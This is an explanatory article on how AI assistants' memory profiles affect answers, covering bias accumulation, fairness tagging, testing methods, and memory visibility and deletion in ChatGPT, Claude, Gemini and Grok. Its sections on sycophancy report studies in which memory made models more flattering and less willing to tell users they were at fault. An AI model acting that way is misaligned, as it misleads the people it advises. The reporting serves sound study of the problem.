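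Hiding profile entries from the model reduces irrelevant use of them, but hiding too many makes the model fail on questions that need them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that sorting entries by area of life, with new areas added where needed, lowered irrelevant use by 8.8 percentage points on average. Fetching only the entries whose wording resembled the question lowered it from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures on questions that needed an entry rose from 23.3% to 71.3%, because a useful entry often shares few words with the question.

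### When memory makes an assistant more agreeable

A profile can also affect whether an assistant tells its user that they are wrong. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 38 US college students, who each sent a research chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, in all of which readers had judged the person asking to be at fault. An answer counted as too agreeable if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

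| Model | Too agreeable with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

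For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This fits the values survey's finding that compact labels distort answers more than conversations do. But the profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the student.

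GPT-4o graded the answers and matched the majority view of three human graders 81.5% of the time. The researchers had to write their own profiles because the companies do not make their memory features available for this kind of testing. The figures therefore show how a profile can affect a model, but the memory in a commercial assistant may have a larger or smaller effect.

In a second task, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible US government policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. The match improved only when the model could accurately infer the student's politics. So even a correct guess about a person's group can narrow the range of views that person hears.

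PersistBench includes 200 questions that call for a neutral answer even though the user's stored entries contain a belief or self-image that favors a particular answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and even GPT-5.2 failed on 59%, again under strict counting on cases chosen to be hard. Sorting the entries by area of life lowered the average failure rate only from 96.5% to around 95%. That is not surprising, since a user's belief about investing is still relevant when they ask about investing. The model needs to treat the belief as the user's opinion and still give the facts.

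### How bias builds up over 100 turns

The profile stayed the same in all of these tests, whereas *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as a memory grows. The researchers wrote 3,776 decision scenarios in nine domains, including race, age, disability and income. In the income scenarios, a model scores a person's creditworthiness or trustworthiness from 0 to 100, and the versions of each scenario differ only in whether the person's income is high, middle or low.

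The researchers combined six models with three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta, and ran each combination for 100 turns. On most turns the user asked an ordinary exam-style question. On a set share of turns, up to 30%, another model rewrote the question to include a prejudiced remark. The user might blame a bad experience on a group, show patronizing concern for its members or present a stereotype as a statistic. Every 20 turns, the researchers paused the conversation and ran the decision scenarios. The model could read its memory during these tests but could not add to it, so the tests did not affect later results.

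They measured bias by how far the average scores of the groups spread apart:

$$\mathrm{GBV}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar{s}_k-\bar{s}\right)^2}$$

$K$ is the number of groups, $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score of group $k$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of those averages. GBV stands for "generalized bias variance", although the formula gives a standard deviation. If people with high, middle and low incomes score 70, 66 and 62 on average, the GBV is about 3.3. If all three groups score 66, it is zero. The GBV is the same whichever group scores higher, so favouring poorer people also counts as bias.

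Bias grew during the conversations, but by very different amounts across models. It barely rose in GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, even with many prejudiced remarks. In DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0, it rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns when 30% of turns contained such a remark. With three evenly spaced groups, a rise from zero to 5.65 would put the top and bottom groups about 14 points apart. Bias grew less in the small Llama-3.2-3B than in larger open models, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker ability to learn from context.

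To test whether prejudice spread between domains, the researchers inserted only one kind of remark at a time. After 80 turns, bias had increased in 70% of the combinations where the remarks and the test concerned different domains. For example, remarks about unreliable poor people often went with harsher decisions about racial minorities. The 70% includes small increases, and about half of the combinations would be expected to rise by chance alone. Remarks about older workers, however, often reduced other biases. The researchers suggest that these remarks shifted the model's focus from religion or nationality to efficiency.

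The experimenters wrote prejudiced remarks into the conversations on purpose, and few real users would make 30 such remarks in 100 turns. The results show that memory can preserve and spread a user's prejudices, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

The people harmed by an assistant's stereotypes would usually be strangers to its user. Suppose a landlord complains to an assistant for months that tenants on low incomes pay late. If that assistant later receives Ana's profile, which lists a low income, it could apply the landlord's complaints to her, although she has never missed a payment. Ana's own assistant could prevent this only by leaving her income out of the profile it passes on.

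### Fairness tags

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies. One, a standing instruction to stay neutral and ignore biased history, helped a little, but it sometimes made the model favour disadvantaged groups, which the measure also counts as bias.

The other remedy, *dynamic memory tagging*, uses a separate model as an auditor. The auditor has no memory, so earlier remarks can't influence it. If it detects possible bias in an exchange, it attaches a tag that names the type and direction, such as "favoring youth". The main model can then treat the tagged remark as the user's opinion.

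This table shows how much bias grew in 80 turns, in GBV points, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the auditor:

| Model and memory system | Without tags | With tags | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 2.55 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.05 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 0.98 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | 2.43 | 1.10 | 55% |
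| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | 0.23 | 0.12 | 48% |

The headline claim of a cut of over 50% thus holds for four of the six combinations. In the tests with one kind of remark at a time, tagging reduced the growth in bias by 40.6% on average, including growth that had crossed from one domain to another, and it helped in 72.6% of cases. Tagging depends on a capable auditor. With Llama-3.2-3B as the auditor, growth fell by at most 31%, and in three of the six combinations it was larger than without tags.

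Ma and colleagues write in their introduction that the auditor tags each exchange before storage, but in describing their method, they have it inspect entries as the main model fetches them. For user profiles, tagging before storage has a practical advantage because the tag can accompany the entry in a handoff. The recipient's model could then receive the warning without running its own auditor, provided that the tag isn't lost in a later summary.

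An auditor that looks for prejudiced remarks would probably miss Ana's entry, because "Has a low income" contains no insult and names no stereotype. To catch it, the auditor would have to compare the entry with the request for recipes and notice that the entry doesn't follow from the request.

### Where personalization ends and stereotyping begins

Researchers disagree about which uses of personal information are wrong. Some tests of voice assistants reward a model for tailoring its reply to the speaker's gender, while others mark the same behaviour as stereotyping. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, point out this contradiction and propose that tailoring to age or gender should count as personalization only if the user asks for it.

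The rule is clear and easy to test, and it would stop an assistant from acting on a guess drawn from cheap recipes. But someone who has told an assistant that they use a wheelchair should not have to request step-free restaurants every time. Answers can also rely on stereotypes even when users ask for tailoring. When Black users in the recommendation study stated their race in a way that invited a tailored answer, Llama 3.1 70B reduced a varied group to a few neighbourhoods, which contained only 7.8% of the cities' Black population. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested contained over half.

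A second rule depends on what changes in the answer. *Memadapter* (2026), a paper on reducing excessive agreement, counts changes of style, tone or format as personalization and changes to facts or morals as sycophancy. This works well for the Reddit dilemmas, where an assistant can be gentle with someone and still tell them they behaved badly. It works less well for practical advice, where the content may need to change too. A person with a nut allergy, for example, needs different recipes.

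PersistBench's grading instructions, which *Memadapter* quotes, allow an answer to use an entry from another part of the user's life if the entry is necessary, if it makes the answer materially more correct, feasible or useful, or if the user asks for it. The allergy can therefore affect a restaurant booking. But the "more correct" condition can also allow models to fill gaps with beliefs about a group, because those beliefs can improve answers on average. In the values survey, most models became more accurate with a profile but still made individuals look more typical than they were.

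People who favour more personalization argue that users want answers that fit their lives. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should start from a middle position and that users should be able to "push it pretty far" from there. That is a good argument for following a stated preference, but a much weaker one for profiling a user as conservative based on an opinion about guns.

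Users' preferences can also mislead an assistant. CJR reports a study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the models that gave them. An assistant that learned only from such ratings would flatter its users more, including those who had asked for honest advice.

PersistBench suggests that the conflict between useful memory and fair answers is limited, which weakens the objection. Models' scores on its 100 questions that call for using a memory entry were only weakly related to their scores on irrelevant use. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% of the questions that needed memory and misused entries on 18% of the others. Gemini 3 Pro did almost as well where memory was needed, failing on 4%, but misused entries on 59.5% of the others.

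None of the three rules is enough by itself, but the first and third work well together if every added detail must also come from the person. If Ana says she has £30 for food this week, suggesting a cheap menu is personalization. But an insurance agent that lists the cheapest cover first because she once asked for cheap recipes is stereotyping her, even if she is poor. People with few savings may need good cover more than others, because they can't easily pay for a loss themselves. The agent can avoid this problem by asking Ana what she wants to spend.

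### Changing one attribute and comparing the answers

A developer can look for irrelevant use directly by changing one attribute in a profile and keeping everything else the same. If the task has nothing to do with the attribute, the answers should not change beyond normal variation. For income, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect questions where income should make no difference, and have several people check them. Add some where it should.
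2. Write one profile and make copies that differ in a single entry. One copy states a high income, one a low income, and one contains no entry about income.
3. Add copies with indirect cues that the product really stores, such as "asked for cheap recipes".
4. Ask every question with every copy in a new session, with the assistant unable to save anything.
5. Have graders score the answers without seeing which profile produced them, and compare the results for each task and cue.

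Changing only one attribute of a profile is harder than it sounds. In their first experiment, Fang and colleagues changed several at once, turning a full professor at Stanford into an adjunct at a regional university, so they could not tell which change had affected the answers. They then built 81 profiles from every combination of three genders, three ages, three religions and three ethnicities.

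The choice of cue can also determine the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a stored line such as "User is a Black male". For eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the better outcome. A tester using a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported in about a third of cases for race and almost a quarter for gender.

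One reason is that a cue brings other differences with it. Dialect, for example, hints at race but also changes a question's grammar and reading level. OLMo2, one of the three models, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect shifted its answers more than it shifted the others'.

These results are a serious problem for general claims about how biased a model is, but less of one for a developer testing a profile, who knows how the product words its entries and can test those exact words. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each separately, which is why step 3 includes indirect cues.

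The figures below are invented. They assume 1,000 questions per task, each asked once with every profile.

| Task | No income entry | "Has a high income" | "Has a low income" | "Asked for cheap recipes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming another person's emotion (correct) | 88% | 84% | 78% | 87% |
| Symptoms (advised to see a doctor) | 72% | 73% | 64% | 77% |
| Unpaid overtime (correct on the law) | 90% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
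| Trouble with bills (mentioned income-based help) | 25% | 4% | 91% | 38% |

The main comparison is between the high-income and low-income columns. Some difference will arise by chance, and for two percentages $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ questions, a rough 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the symptoms, the gap is 9 percentage points and the margin of error is about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The assistant sends fewer people to a doctor when it has an entry about a low income, so the developer should block that entry from medical questions. For the overtime questions, the gap of 1 point is well within the margin of about 3.

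The emotion questions show why the column without an income entry is useful. Accuracy is 4 points lower with a high income than with no income entry, and another 6 points lower with a low income. Closing the gap between the two incomes would still leave both users worse off than if the assistant had ignored their incomes.

For the symptoms, the two cues for a low income have opposite effects. Compared with no entry, the explicit statement lowers the share of people advised to see a doctor by 8 percentage points, and the request for recipes raises it by 5. Averaging the two would show a fall of 1.5 points and make the assistant look almost fair.

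A large gap is the right result for the questions about bills, since someone with a low income may qualify for help that others can't get. If the assistant had given the same answers to those questions in every column, it would probably have been ignoring the profile, and a perfect score on the other tasks would be little evidence of how it handles income.

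## Showing people what is held about them and who received it

A developer can test whether an income entry changes an assistant's medical advice. Ana can't run that test, and she can't object to "has a low income" until she knows that the assistant saved it. To judge her profile, she would need to see:

- **The entries, in the words the assistant uses.** A heading such as "health and diet" would hide the mistake that "manages diabetes" reveals.
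- **The source of each entry.** The chat about medicine would remind her that she had asked on her father's behalf.
- **Whether she stated it or the assistant inferred it.** She could then check the guesses first.
- **Which entries shaped a given answer.** She found the low-sugar menu dull but had no reason to connect it with diabetes.
- **Who received each entry.** If she corrects the assistant's copy, the insurance agent still has its own.

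### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

Anthropic makes the strongest promise about entries, telling users that everything Claude remembers is listed under "Topics" in the settings, as short files they can open. People who let Claude remember sensitive subjects also get a notice each time it saves something about one. Older versions of the mobile app can't display that notice, so Claude doesn't save such information there.

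Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* on 10 November that Gemini's equivalent, a newer page, sorts details into categories such as relationships and work, and keeps a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan and use Gemini in English. Keverenge could still open it outside the country on a free account, but only in a browser. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats. The summary recorded this in English, so someone who chats in Afrikaans has to check a translation of their own words.

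This table compares the three products, mainly from their makers' help pages:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of checking | 27 October 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Entries | A high-level summary that may omit details; some accounts also have a list of saved memories | A list of topics, described as complete | A summary by category, for eligible accounts |
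| Source of each entry | No link described for each line of the summary | No link described for each topic | No link described for each entry; a history of changes |
| Stated or inferred | No label described | No label described | No label described |
| What shaped an answer | "Sources" may appear below it and may be incomplete | Searches of past chats are visible, with links to the chats | Gemini tries to explain what it used; the user can ask |
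| Recipients | No log described | No log described | No general log described; a review before phone calls and a transcript afterwards |

A user who followed these help pages would find no way to separate the assistant's guesses from their own statements, and no list of who had received either. These features could exist without appearing on the pages.

Gemini's phone calls come closest to having a record of handoffs. Google asks for the user's approval before a call and keeps a transcript in their activity. For other tasks, Google warns that Gemini will give third parties necessary information, possibly including a name, an address or something the user finds sensitive. Users can also review task activity, but Google doesn't describe a page that lists all the recipients.

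### Why a summary differs from what the assistant uses

OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary page shows the "highlights" of the information ChatGPT has about a person. It says a detail may be missing because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that the page doesn't display individually. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps, so a person could find no mistakes in the summary and still get an answer based on an email they had forgotten.

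Claude's list of topics has a similar limit, even if it is complete. On paid plans, Claude can also search past conversations, so a remark that never became a topic can still affect an answer. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the topics Claude made from it, so a topic may remain after the only record that could show whether it was right is gone.

A list of sources beneath one answer should be easier to get right, because the application knows exactly which notes it put in front of the model. It is harder to know which of them made a difference. In the notation used earlier, the model chooses its answer given its instructions $I$, the new message $o_t$ and the fetched notes $m_t$. To measure the influence of one entry $e$, a developer could compare

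$$\pi_\theta(a \mid I, o_t, m_t) \quad\text{with}\quad \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o_t, m_t \setminus \{e\})$$

that is, the likely answers with the entry and without it. Ten fetched entries would need at least ten extra runs. Entries can also cover for one another. If Ana's profile contains both "manages diabetes" and "prefers low-sugar food", removing either one might leave the menu unchanged, and the test would wrongly clear both.

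OpenAI tells users that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", but doesn't explain on its help page how ChatGPT selects the ones it shows. A company could list everything the application fetched, which would be complete but include notes that had no effect, or only what seems to have mattered, which is an estimate. Users need to know which kind of list they are reading. For an older display of this kind, Google warned in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label "Your saved info" could occasionally appear by mistake.

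Gemini has offered a rough version of the comparison above. As of March 2026, users of its Personal Intelligence feature could select "Try without personalization" to regenerate an answer. If Ana's new menu included dessert and the first did not, she would have reason to look for an entry about sugar. One comparison proves little, because answers vary by chance. The button also removes all personalization at once, so she would still have to find the entry herself.

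### Asking the assistant, opening the settings or requesting the data

All three companies have encouraged users to ask their AI assistants about the information held on them. OpenAI suggests chatting with the model to learn more about a part of the summary, and Google suggests the prompt "What do you know about me?" After a memory import, Anthropic has offered a button that starts a new chat with the question "What did you learn about me?" 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini users can also ask whether a particular answer used information from past chats.

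Asking takes a few seconds, but Ellis found Gemini's replies inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. This is unsurprising, because the model can report only on the notes that the application fetches for the question, and a general question may not bring up an entry about diabetes. The answer may also leave out some of the notes the model received or add a plausible guess. The model also has no direct access to the reasons for its earlier answers.

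The *FORGETMENOT* audit found that specific questions can still reveal information that a settings page leaves out. If Ana asks, "Do you have anything about my health?" and the assistant mentions diabetes, that is worth checking, ideally by asking for the chat it came from and opening it. A reply that it has nothing is only weak evidence that no health information is stored.

A settings page is better for checking what a company says it has stored, since the person doesn't have to guess which questions to ask, but the company decides what to include. A legal access request is slower and can return files that few people would want to read, but it can reach records the settings page doesn't show, such as the logs Dash and colleagues studied. Anthropic says ordinary data exports include all of Claude's memory data, so a user may not need a formal request to get the memory entries.

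Software can help with a long export. TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool* describes a free tool from the privacy company Proton that analyses a chat history exported from ChatGPT or Claude. The reporter got a far more detailed profile than expected, along with a four-figure "ad value" in dollars. Such a report shows what a model could infer from the chats, but not what ChatGPT has concluded or sent to anyone. Uploading the history also gives another company the whole record, although Proton says it deletes the data immediately.

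### What 18 users wanted to know

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text for a model to read before it answers.) The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly students or graduates. The researchers recruited them through online questionnaires and paid each 100 yuan. They held the interviews by video call in Chinese and focused on ChatGPT. Two researchers checked on a fifth of the material that they applied the categories the same way, then sorted the comments into themes. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

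Many participants misunderstood what memory was. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation, and others thought it added their chats to the model's training data. Several admitted they didn't know, and one participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature. These misunderstandings matter for consent as well as display, because someone who expects the assistant to forget everything when a chat ends may tell it more.

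Participants' complaints about accuracy included memories that were wrong or turned up in the wrong place. One participant's old questions about combustion reappeared in material for an unrelated course. Another said ChatGPT kept rewriting code to match the first version of a request, so they had to start afresh. That problem may have come from a single long conversation rather than a stored profile. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes confused different kinds of memory, so the study is weak evidence of how often profile entries are wrong.

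The study is better evidence of what people couldn't see. Participants disliked having no say in what the assistant added. One complained that it announced updates to memory but never showed which memories it had used, and wondered whether it used all of them every time. Another objected to how it condensed what people said, and thought users should write their own entries with "no need for the LLM to refine". Inferences bothered people most. One participant compared them to "running naked", and others wanted the assistant to show what it had inferred and how confident it was.

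ChatGPT's Sources display has since addressed part of the complaint about use. The complaint about inference still applies, as none of the three help pages describes a label for guesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new memories should stay "pending" until the user approves them, and that the assistant should present important inferences as questions. The sample was small, young and well educated, and the participants described what they wanted without trying it, so they might have found approving every memory less attractive after a month.

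### Profiles built to be read

Researchers had been building profiles that their subjects could inspect and change for decades before chatbots had memory. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, called them *scrutable user models*. In the software she described in 1995, each part of a profile came with a list of the evidence behind it. The program drew its conclusions from that list when it needed them, so a user could ask the reason for a conclusion and see the actual evidence. Most assistants now save the conclusion and keep the evidence elsewhere, if at all.

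Marek Czarkowski, who worked with Kay, built a scrutable holiday-planning website called SASY. In user tests, people were unlikely to inspect their profiles unprompted, but they did better when he gave them a particular change to make. This suggests showing people a profile entry when it affects something, since a settings page gives them no particular task.

People don't always improve a profile by editing it. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested a personalized news service that let readers view and edit the keywords representing their interests. Readers liked the openness and trusted the service more, but their edits could make its recommendations worse. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendation* (Mysore and colleagues, 2023) instead described interests with short, readable phrases, and participants in its user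 study improved their recommendations by editing them.

The two systems differed in too many ways to attribute the results to the phrases alone. But the results fit the argument Radlinski, Balog and colleagues made in 2022 for writing recommender profiles in ordinary language, which a person can read without knowing how the system weighs each word. The news study is also a limited guide to assistants, because readers may be poor judges of which keywords predict the articles they will enjoy, while Ana is well placed to know whether she has diabetes.

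None of these studies measured how often people notice a false entry in an assistant's profile of them. To find out, researchers could change a few entries in copies of volunteers' profiles, ask the volunteers to review them, and count the changes each person caught and the true entries they wrongly rejected. The changes should include plausible mistakes, such as a relative's illness listed as the volunteer's own, because almost anyone would spot a wrong name.

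### A handoff log for Ana

Even a perfect view of Ana's profile would tell her nothing about where the entries had gone. An assistant could keep a log of its handoffs and open it with a summary: "In November, your assistant sent guesses about your health and income to two services. They contacted others." The details might look like this:

| When | Who received it | What they received | Why | Where it came from | Did you approve it? |
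|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Nov, 18:40 | Meal-planning agent | "User manages diabetes"; "User has a low income" | To plan seven dinners | The assistant's guesses from your chats on 2 and 3 Nov | You asked for the menu but did not see these entries |
| 9 Nov, 18:41 | Grocery price service, through the meal planner | "Low-sugar dinners, low budget" | To price ingredients | The meal planner's wording | No |
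| 16 Nov, 09:15 | Insurance-comparison agent | "User manages diabetes"; "User has a low income" | To compare policies | The same guesses | You asked for quotes but did not see these entries |
| 16 Nov, 09:20 | Insurers, through the insurance agent | Not reported | To get quotes | Unknown | No |

Ana could find the mistake in the first row without knowing anything about AI. She could use the third row to decide which company to contact first, because a false record of illness can do more harm in an insurance quote than in a menu. Each guess should link to the chat it came from and to a way to dispute it.

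The log has to record the exact words the assistant sent, because a list of the entries it fetched, though easier to produce, wouldn't show which details the model included in its message. The application should save a copy of the outgoing message and mark the personal details in it. It should also write the log itself, since a model that shares something by mistake can't be relied on to report it.

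Ana's assistant can confirm only what it sent. The second row depends on a report from the meal planner, and the fourth is marked "Not reported" because the insurance agent didn't send one. That row is still worth including because it gives Ana a question to ask the insurance agent. Permission tokens would fill some of these gaps, but they couldn't show what a recipient did with a copy it already had.

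Moving to another assistant creates a different gap in the record. With the copy-and-paste import that Sanglaji announced for Gemini, the old assistant can record when Ana asked for a summary, but not where she pasted it. The new assistant would have to start its own log by recording that she supplied the text and which service it came from.

### Whether people will look, and who else might

A complete log would soon become unreadable. At the rate of tool calls assumed earlier, it could grow by up to 1,800 lines a month. Most calls need no personal information, so the assistant could leave those out of the main view, group the rest by recipient, and put health, money and inferred entries at the top. A log is less of a burden than a consent prompt because Ana can ignore it until she needs it. Zhang and colleagues note that more control can tire people out, which is a reason to keep the number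 of decisions small but not much of a reason to hide the record.

The objection that few people look is harder to answer. One participant in the interview study had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. The chance that a person catches a false entry is roughly

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{opens the page}) \times P(\text{page shows the entry}) \times P(\text{notices the error})$$

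Suppose that 20% of people open the settings page, that it shows 80% of false entries, and that readers notice 70% of those they see. With these invented rates, a false entry has only an 11% chance of being noticed, or 16% if readers notice every one they see. If the assistant instead showed everyone the entry just before sending it, even distracted users who noticed only 40% of errors would catch more than three times the original 11%. A settings page therefore can't be the main safeguard for risky entries. It is still useful to people who already suspect a problem, and a few careful users can expose a fault that affects everyone.

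A readable profile can also harm the person it describes. In five minutes on Ana's phone, a jealous partner could learn more from a page of short entries than from her chats. Hiding the page wouldn't prevent this, because the partner could ask the assistant what it knows about her. Requiring a password to view sensitive entries would help more, if the assistant also required it before answering questions about them. Lock-screen notices should mention that there is something to review, but not the illness. OpenAI already leaves memory sources out of conversations that users share by link.

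Employers may also be able to read what is held about a person. Anthropic tells organisations that account owners can't view or edit an individual member's memories, but also that administrators can export all memory. An employee could easily take the first statement as a promise of privacy and miss the second.

The log keeps another copy of whatever the assistant sent. If Ana deletes "manages diabetes" from her profile, it would still be in two rows of the log. Ellis had a smaller version of this problem after removing the fact about the cats. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that something about cats had changed in the summary. Replacing the text in the log with a hash wouldn't protect Ana much, because anyone could hash the names of a few hundred common illnesses and look for a match. Deleting the rows would protect her from someone who opened her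 account, but she would lose the record of which companies still had the false entry. The assistant could let her lock or download the log. It could also keep each row only until the recipient confirms that it has corrected or deleted its copy, or until she chooses to remove the row.

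## Correcting, deleting and disputing an entry

Ana's log shows that two services received the entry "user manages diabetes". She can delete it from her settings in a few seconds, but the assistant could write it again from the same chat, other entries may depend on it, and the insurance agent has its own copy.

A full correction takes seven steps. The order matters, because deleting an entry too early can remove the links that show where it went.

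1. Find the entry. Ana opens it from the log, then asks the assistant specific questions about her health in case there is another version that the settings page leaves out.
2. Trace its source and its derived entries. The source is her chat of 2 November about her father's medicine. The derived entries may include "prefers low-sugar food" in her own profile, as well as the meal planner's "low-sugar dinners" and whatever the insurance agent told insurers.
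3. Change or remove it. Ana can delete the entry or replace it with "asked about diabetes medicine for her father". Deleting it keeps her father's illness out of her profile, while replacing it explains the chat to any system that reads it later.
4. Stop the assistant from writing it again. Ana can delete the chat, or keep the chat and save a correction that the assistant must check before it adds anything about her health.
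5. Notify the recipients. The meal planner and the insurance agent need the correction, and so do the companies they contacted.
6. Confirm the result. Ana asks for a new menu in a fresh chat, looks for any sign of the old entry, and waits for a reply from each recipient.
7. Review decisions already made. She has eaten the dinners, so there is nothing to redo. The insurance comparison needs a fresh run, and if she has already bought a policy, she should tell the insurer that the health information was wrong.

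Ana can do the third step alone in most products, but the tracing and the notices depend on records that only the assistant and the recipients have.

### What users can change, and what stays behind

The main assistants offer several controls with similar names that remove different things. This table follows the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
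|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | Stops its use in later answers | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | Removes that conversation | Any separate memory saved from it |
| ChatGPT: turn memory off | Stops personalisation from memory | Past chats, which can produce new entries if the user turns memory on again |
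| ChatGPT: disconnect an app | Prevents further access to the app | Conversations that already used its content |
| Claude: edit or delete a topic | Changes what later conversations start from | The chats it came from |
| Claude: delete a chat | Removes that conversation | Topics that Claude saved from it |
| Gemini: edit or delete saved info | Changes that item | Copies that third-party apps already hold |

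"Don't mention this again" is the easiest of these to misunderstand. If Ana selected it for the diabetes entry, ChatGPT might stop bringing up diabetes while the information remained in its source. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something completely to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, the file library and connected apps.

In the older version of Claude's memory, which some organisations still use, deleting a conversation also removes it from the memory summary, according to Anthropic. The current version doesn't do this, so long-standing users may still expect deleting a chat to remove the entry.

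Corrections seldom reach beyond the product in which they are made. OpenAI and Anthropic describe no way to send one to a connected tool or to a service that has imported the profile. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a one-time copy-and-paste, with no later syncing. If Ana had moved her profile from ChatGPT to Claude before she found the mistake, she would have to correct it in both. Pasting in a new export might not be enough, because Claude extracts individual entries from the text and could add the corrected entry without removing the old one. The export prompt includes a request for "preferences and corrections I've made to your behavior", so a correction made before the move might be transferred.

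### Why Grok was told never to confirm

Users can also ask an assistant to forget something, but then have to decide whether to believe its reply. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed could delete a memory in the app but still doubted that the company had removed it from its database.

xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. The Chinese blogger 云中江树 (2025), in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!*, reproduced the version for Grok 3 that xAI had released by 16 May 2025. In it, xAI instructs Grok never to confirm to a user "that you have modified, forgotten, or won't save a memory".

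xAI gives no reason in the prompt, but the lines around the instruction suggest one. Grok was to assume that every chat would go into memory. If a user wanted it to forget something, it was to explain how they could do this themselves, either by picking the chat from a menu or, where there was no menu, by deleting the conversation. If Grok had no means of changing its own memory, a reply such as "I've forgotten that" would have been false. On this reading, the rule protects users from a promise the model can't keep.

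It is also consistent with xAI's promise at launch, quoted by eWeek, that users could "see exactly what Grok knows and choose what to forget". A menu can let users do both without the model's help. xAI (2025) told users that it would remove deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, except for data no longer linked to the account and anything it had to keep for safety, security or legal reasons.

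The instruction is a year and a half old and may no longer apply. Even at the time, the published prompt may not have matched the one in use. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison found that it omitted text that xAI later blamed for offensive replies.

xAI's rule against confirming anything leaves users not knowing whether an entry was deleted, whatever the reason for the rule. The application can tell them, because it carries out the deletion and can check the store afterwards. A useful receipt for Ana might read: "Deleted 'user manages diabetes' on 18 November at 10:05. We also deleted one entry based on it. We will keep the old version until 18 December. One of two recipients has confirmed the deletion."

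The line about the old version matters because deletion often isn't immediate. For example, Anthropic says that deleting a memory from the memory stores it offers developers doesn't delete the memory's earlier versions, which remain for a set period. A receipt would also help people who use Claude at work. Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to their own memories, so an employee who corrected an entry would have trouble proving it months later.

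### Entries that outlive the one they came from

Suppose that Ana's assistant has used "manages diabetes" to write "prefers low-sugar food". Deleting the first entry does nothing to the second. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, put this in a formula. Let $D^-$ be the stored entries that descend from an original entry before a deletion, $D^+$ those that remain afterwards, and $R$ the set of entries deleted. Then

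$$D^+ = D^- \setminus R$$

If $R$ contains only the original entry, $D^+$ is the same as $D^-$. Records of what the agent did while using the entry also stay unchanged, and a system that summarises them can reintroduce the mistake. In Ana's case, one such record could be a chat in which the assistant offers sugar-free recipes and she thanks it. A model that processes the chat later may treat it as evidence of diabetes, although the assistant had introduced the idea.

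The study, dated 19 October 2026, tested whether agents do better when they don't store conclusions. Three open-weight models worked on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, adding to its memory along the way. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't practised. They repeated the experiment three times.

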